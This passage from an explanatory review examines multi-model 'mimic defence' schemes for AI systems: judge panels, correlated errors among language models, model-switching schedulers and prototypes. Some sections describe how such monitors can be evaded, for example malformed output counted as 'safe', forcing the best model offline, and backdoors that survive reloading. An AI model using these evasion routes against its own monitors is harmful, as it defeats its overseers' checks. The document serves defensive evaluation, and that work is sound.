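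To check the reference labels, Chen and colleagues had another AI model label 100 of the replies, and its labels matched the reference on 99. They call this human validation in one of the paper's figures. Only nine of the 100 replies were harmful according to the reference, so a labeller that called everything safe would have matched it on 91. The check rules out gross errors in the reference but provides little evidence of how well it recognises harm.

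On average, the share of harmful replies rose with each additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two, so an operator could let replies with no votes through, log those with one and send the rest for closer review. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of triage and say HeteroGuard is not a complete guardrail. They also say it lacks the dynamic part of DHR, because the same three judges are used throughout.

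HeteroGuard is only a weak test of resistance to attacks. Jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules, made up 6% of the prompts, and prompt injections, which insert instructions to override the original ones, made up 7%. Chen and colleagues give no separate results for either and did not test attacks on the judges. An attacker might exploit their rule for malformed output, which counts any reply other than 1 or 0 as a vote for "safe", so a text that confused two judges into breaking format would pass.

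### How often language models make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different families helps only if their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions (71 models), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set (349 models), they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

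Wu's reply to the problem of transfer is that models fooled by the same input still tend to give different wrong answers. For ordinary errors on the first collection, that was true less than half the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a worse result on a narrower test, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Correlation between errors also limits how much a large panel can add. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

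k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

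All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they gave the same wrong answer, so an arbiter would have seen a unanimous panel. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Kohli found a similar result, two effective votes, on a different task where judges chose the better of two replies.

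Estimates of error correlation for other tasks vary widely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 of them equivalent to 1.65 independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 among five models solving 500 everyday calculations, and cites the only partial overlap in their failures as a reason to combine them.

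Buying models from different companies only weakly guarantees variety. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but accurate models share many errors even when their makers and designs differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a comparison of 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. Pairing a model reluctant to commit with a decisive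 one worked better.

When models make such similar errors, a vote can be less accurate than the best single model. Kohli's panel scored lower than the best single judge on two of three datasets (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%) and about the same on the third (72.0% against 71.8%). On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

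These comparisons measure ordinary errors and identify the best model after the fact. They don't cover the case that matters most to Wu, in which the best model contains a backdoor. An operator in that position would want the other models too, even if using them made everyday answers somewhat less accurate. Hallucinations, however, are ordinary errors, so the case for a vote over one strong model is much weaker for them.

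The choice of voting rule should also depend on which models make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate frontier judges were even less independent. The best voting method depended on whether errors were shared by most of the panel or only a small group. For example, if three judges in a panel of seven nearly always err together, an arbiter could count them as one vote, but this would not help if all seven erred together. Hossain and colleagues therefore advise using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method before applying it to new ones.

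## Replacing models during operation, and the prototypes built so far

An attack that beats a fixed group of models once can beat it again, so Wu's design keeps changing which models are in the group.

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*, describe the usual arrangement, which can use any kind of component. With AI models it would work like this:

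1. The operator builds a pool of sub-models, and a scheduler puts a few of them online and keeps the rest on standby.
2. The online sub-models answer each request, and the arbiter compares their answers.
3. When one sub-model disagrees with the others, the scheduler takes it offline for cleaning and brings in a standby. It may also make swaps when nothing looks wrong, so that the line-up is hard to predict.
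4. The record of disagreements influences later choices. For example, a sub-model that often dissents may come online less often.

The cleaning step suits servers better than neural networks. If a hacker takes over a name server, wiping the machine and reinstalling its software removes the hacker. An adversarial example leaves the network unchanged, so there is nothing to clean. A backdoor is part of the weights, so reloading the same file restores it. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security*, DHR assumes that components drawn from the pool contain no malicious code planted in advance. For neural networks, this assumption leaves much of the backdoor problem unaddressed.

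### What switching adds

Suppose a pool holds nine models, with three online at a time. An attacker has an image that makes three of the nine give the same wrong answer, while the other six answer correctly. The scheduler can choose 84 different sets of three, and the wrong answer wins a majority vote in 19 of them, or 23%.

If the operator picks one trio at random and keeps it, the attack has a 23% chance of working, and if it works once it works every time. When the scheduler instead draws a new trio for each request, the attack works on 23% of requests, so random switching alone doesn't make the system harder to fool on average. It does prevent an attacker from reliably repeating a successful attack, which matters if they have to fool a face-recognition gate every morning. But an attacker who needs only one success has a 92% chance of getting it within ten tries.

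Feedback should lower the attack's success rate. In 45 of the 84 trios, the image fools exactly one model, so the vote still gives the right answer and the disagreement points to a vulnerable model. If the scheduler takes that model offline, the success rate falls from 23% to 11%, and removing a second vulnerable model reduces it to zero.

In 18 trios, however, two fooled models outvote the correct one. The scheduler then removes the correct model, and the attack's success rate rises to 29%. In the last trio all three models give the same wrong answer, so nothing triggers a replacement. Feedback still helps on balance, because the scheduler removes a fooled model in 45 trios and a correct one in only 18. If the image fooled five of the nine models, the scheduler would remove a correct model in 40 trios and a fooled one in only 30. Feedback therefore helps when an attack fools a small part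 of the pool, but it can do harm when the attack fools most of it.

### False alarms and attacks on the scheduler

Models also disagree when nobody is attacking. The three models with independent errors in the earlier example disagreed on 27% of inputs, so a scheduler that reacted to every disagreement would switch models very often. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* warns that simple comparison rules raise many false alarms on complex outputs such as those from AI models, while more sophisticated arbiters add delay and cost.

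An operator could replace a model only when its output differs from the majority's much more often than usual. This would reduce false alarms but miss rare attacks, because a backdoor that an attacker uses once a month would hardly change how often the model's output differs.

An attacker could also exploit the replacement rule. Someone who found inputs that fooled only the best model could send them repeatedly until the scheduler took that model offline, then attack the weaker models that remained.

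The arbiter and scheduler are more direct targets. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* says DHR has to trust both, so they must either run in hardware-protected environments or be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet their specifications. If an attacker controls the arbiter, the whole defence fails. Some researchers want to train the scheduler by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best. The survey acknowledges that adversarial inputs can mislead such a scheduler too. It suggests using DHR to tolerate errors by individual schedulers, but the schedulers would then need an arbiter of their own.

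### Choosing the next line-up

Switching models achieves little if the new line-up has the same weaknesses as the old one. For example, if models A, B and C are online and A and B share a flaw, replacing C with D still leaves the flawed models in the majority. Fu and colleagues at Southeast University point out that earlier schedulers checked for shared flaws only within each line-up, not for flaws that persisted from one line-up to the next.

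Their scheduler keeps a record of the inputs on which each component fails, and treats failures on very similar inputs as one vulnerability. With 2l + 1 components online, a majority vote is at risk when at least l + 1 fail together. The scheduler estimates how likely that is from the share of known inputs on which it happens:

P(A) ≈ (number of known inputs in A) / (number of known inputs),

where A is the set of inputs on which at least l + 1 components fail. It then uses the weaknesses of the previous line-up to decide which component to replace.

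The estimate becomes accurate as the record grows if the known inputs are independent random samples of what the system will face. This assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker deliberately looks for the inputs in A. The record must also include which answers were wrong. If those labels come from the arbiter's own votes, mistakes shared by the majority will never enter the record as failures.

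In simulations, attacks on this system were about one-twelfth as likely to succeed as attacks on the best earlier scheduler. Five online components gave about the same security as seven under the earlier method. Fu and colleagues also tested the system on machine-learning classification with real data, and it kept 97% of its performance under various attacks. Two existing defences, Proda and TRIM, kept at most 96% and 90%, and their results varied more between attacks. The one-point lead over Proda's best result is much less impressive than the twelvefold improvement in simulation.

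Shao, He and Liu (2025), in *Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture*, also try to reduce the overhead of scheduling. Their arbiter uses feedback from differences between outputs, and their scheduler accounts for the benefit to the whole system. They report that the design lowered both the attack success rate and the average failure rate. Both matter because a scheduler that keeps changing components to confuse attackers might also bring unreliable ones online. Shao and colleagues, some of whom work at Purple Mountain Laboratories, present the design as mimic defence in general and report no test on AI models.

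### Switching between neural networks

The idea of switching between neural networks predates Wu's programme. In *MTDeep* (2017), Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposed a system that picks one network at random for each image. The networks don't vote, so the system can't detect disagreement between them. It relies on what the researchers call differential immunity, meaning that an attack that works on one network should fail on the others.

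They treat the choice of network as a game in which the attacker eventually learns how likely each network is to be chosen. They warn that choosing networks with equal probability can be less secure than using a single network, because it uses weak networks as often as strong ones.

In their figures for three networks that read handwritten digits, an attack aimed at one network cut its accuracy to between 2% and 12% and left the others at between 24% and 75%. Suppose every image comes from an attacker who knows the odds of each network being chosen and picks the most damaging of the three attacks. The best single network would then be right 11.6% of the time. Choosing equally among the three would give 24.5%. The best possible odds would give about 29%, so the system would still misread about seven images in ten.

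Qin, Wang and colleagues at the PLA Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou came closer to DHR in *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which drew on Wu's mimic defence, among other work. They used 17 networks for CIFAR-10, most of them in several versions trained with different amounts of random noise added to the images. Before each request, the system randomly chose how many networks to use (one to three), which architectures, and which noise levels. It then added up the chosen networks' outputs.

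The system was right on 93.4% of clean images, while the best single networks in the collection scored 96.2% without noise training. The 93.4% comes from running the system on each image many times and taking the most frequent answer, so a user who ran it once might get a worse answer.

Qin and colleagues compared the system with a fixed ensemble of noise-trained networks, which is the right comparison for judging what switching adds. The results were mixed:

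- Switching helped when the attacker could follow the networks' gradients and was content with any wrong answer. The strongest attacker saw the current line-up at every step but couldn't predict the next one.
- When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, switching helped against small changes to the image but not always against larger ones.
- When the attacker saw only the system's outputs and would accept any error, switching was no better than the fixed ensemble.

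An attacker who knew half the pool but never saw the current line-up did about as well as the strongest attacker when any wrong answer counted as a success, and better with PGD. Hiding the line-up therefore gives little protection if the attacker can get hold of much of the pool. The system was less robust when it used six to eight networks per request or only one architecture. With only one architecture, it could be more vulnerable than an ordinary ensemble.

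These results are five years old, and the gradient attacks ran for only 20 steps. Attacks designed for a particular random ensemble can do far more damage than standard ones, so Qin's results probably overstate how well the defence works. The system also chose networks at random, without using their earlier answers as feedback.

Later AI work in Wu's programme has not filled that gap. The 2024 paper verified only diversity, and neither it nor HeteroGuard claims to test full DHR. Fu's classification test comes closer to the full loop, but its components were not large language models.

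### Prototypes

The team behind the 2024 paper entered an object detector made of several sub-models as a target in the sixth "QiangWang" Mimic Defense International Elite Challenge. The team organised the contest and disclosed only one sub-model to the contestants. They write that the detector effectively resisted adversarial and backdoor attacks, but they don't report how many attacks were attempted or how many succeeded.

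The team's test on traffic signs explains the contest's rules. Attacks on one sub-model badly damaged its ability to detect signs but harmed the others less. The contest was therefore a grey-box test, and its result is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who obtains or imitates the other sub-models.

Mimic equipment without AI has faced larger public tests. In 2020, industrial internet devices withstood more than 950,000 attacks from 40 teams over several days without interruption, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security*. The number of attacks is a poor measure of difficulty because a script can send thousands that all fail for the same reason. The 2026 contest in Nanjing, which has an AI track and a category for common-mode flaws, could be more informative if the organisers publish the successful attacks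 as well as the failed ones.

*Security&safety issues and endogenous security for intelligent connected vehicles* (Jia and Li, 2024) reports that DHR suppressed 100% of differential-mode faults in white-box injection tests, in which testers who know the system's internals insert faults directly into it. Jia and Li work at Purple Mountain Laboratories and Shanghai University.

The 100% figure shows that comparison and replacement worked in those tests, which is useful to know before deploying DHR in a car, but it doesn't measure how often components fail together. If a vehicle had 1,000 faults, of which 990 made the outputs differ and 10 made them wrong in the same way, DHR could suppress all 990 and score 100% while the 10 dangerous faults went undetected.

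In *Multi-cloud resource scheduling intelligent system with endogenous security*, Cai and He (2024) describe a system they built at China Telecom's research institute to allocate computing resources across several clouds. Their model has four channels that reason from basic principles, expert rules, past cases and machine learning. The version they designed for use has two, one based on rules and one on an AI model. While one channel works, another stands by. If the working channel fails, the standby takes over and the system repairs the failed one.

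A set of written rules and a neural network differ far more than two neural networks do, so an adversarial example is unlikely to fool both. But this pairing works only for tasks that rules can do well, which excludes most uses of language models. Keeping one channel on standby also gives up the main advantage of arbitration. If an attacker makes the working channel give bad answers without crashing it, the system has no second answer to compare them with.

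Cai and He found the two-channel system more reliable than a single channel in experiments with operating logs. Their reliability model gives each channel a constant failure rate λ, so its chance of failing by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The system fails only if both channels do, so its chance of failure is the product of theirs. If each channel has a 10% chance of failing within a month, the system has a 1% chance. But without repairs, two equally reliable channels last on average only 1.5 times as long as one, so much of the benefit depends on quick repair. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the channels fail independently, which is not true if an attacker finds a flaw in each and exploits both at once.

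### What it costs to run

Running three similar models on every request takes about three times the computing of running one, and standby models need memory to take over quickly. The figure often cited for endogenous security, less than 3% added processor and memory use, comes from a trial on a live 5G core network. That system controlled traffic between parts of the network and did not run several AI models on the same input. The figure also leaves out the work of building and maintaining a varied pool.

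The delay depends on the arbitration rule. Suppose each of three models answers within a second 95% of the time, and their delays are independent. All three will answer within a second only 86% of the time, so an arbiter that waits for every answer will be slower than a single model. But at least two will do so 99% of the time, so an arbiter that replies as soon as two models agree may often be faster. The third answer can still go to the scheduler when it arrives.

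The supply of models is probably a harder limit than computing power. Qin's team produced variety easily by adding noise in training, but eight of the 51 noise-trained versions did no better than guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the team used some networks without noise training instead. Even the network that scored 96.2% without noise training fell to 83.4% at the highest noise level.

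For language models, an operator would more likely rent the models in the pool from several companies, and models from different companies often make the same errors. The companies update and withdraw their models on their own schedules. Each change would make the scheduler's record of past failures less reliable, and the operator would have to retest which models fail together.
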